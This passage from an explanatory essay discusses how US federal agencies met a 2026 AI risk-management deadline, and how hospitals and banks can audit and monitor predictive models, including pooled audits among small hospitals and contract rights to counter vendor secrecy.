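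Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements, with mixed results. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from service. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which may be right but also meant the requirements no longer applied to them. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services were among those that had published no update, so the public could not tell whether they had done the tests.

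Both American policies exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, so they probably wouldn't cover systems like Robodebt's averaging or MiDAS's automatic fraud findings, even at a federal agency or a large bank. An institution that wants to avoid those failures should audit its decisions whether or not the system legally counts as AI.

### Costs, secrecy and small institutions

The hospital's audit takes 50 hours a month, about a third of one person's job, which is modest for a service that covers 24,000 patients a year. A hospital with a tenth of the patients would have to check every uncalled patient to get nearly the same protection, which would take almost ten times as much staff time per patient. It will probably check only 20, which is too few to detect much.

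Ten small hospitals that use the same model could each check 20 patients and combine the results. This would take each hospital five hours and would catch a doubling of the error rate as reliably as the large hospital does, provided that the fault affects all ten, as a faulty update from the vendor would. If a broken data feed doubled the error rate at only one hospital, the combined rate would rise from 5% to just 5.5%, too small a change to detect reliably. Each hospital therefore still has to monitor its own inputs, which software can do with little effort.

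Institutions can reasonably spend less on testing and monitoring when less is at stake. The bank guidance ties the rigour of testing to a model's importance. Abdelqader and colleagues accept ordinary review for patient leaflets that staff draft with AI, but want local validation and monitoring for risk alerts. A small institution that cannot afford local validation and monitoring for a high-stakes model has a good reason not to buy the model, unless its current method is clearly worse. In that case, refusing the model could harm more patients than using it with a shared audit.

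Vendor secrecy hinders repairing a failing predictor more than it hinders detecting the failure. Outsiders showed that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high without knowing its search terms, but they could only guess at the cause. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but still considers it sound practice to monitor the model's results. A buyer needs the right to log every prediction, to hear about updates and to share its test results with other buyers. These rights are easiest to get before signing the contract, and a group of hospitals is more likely to get them than a single hospital.
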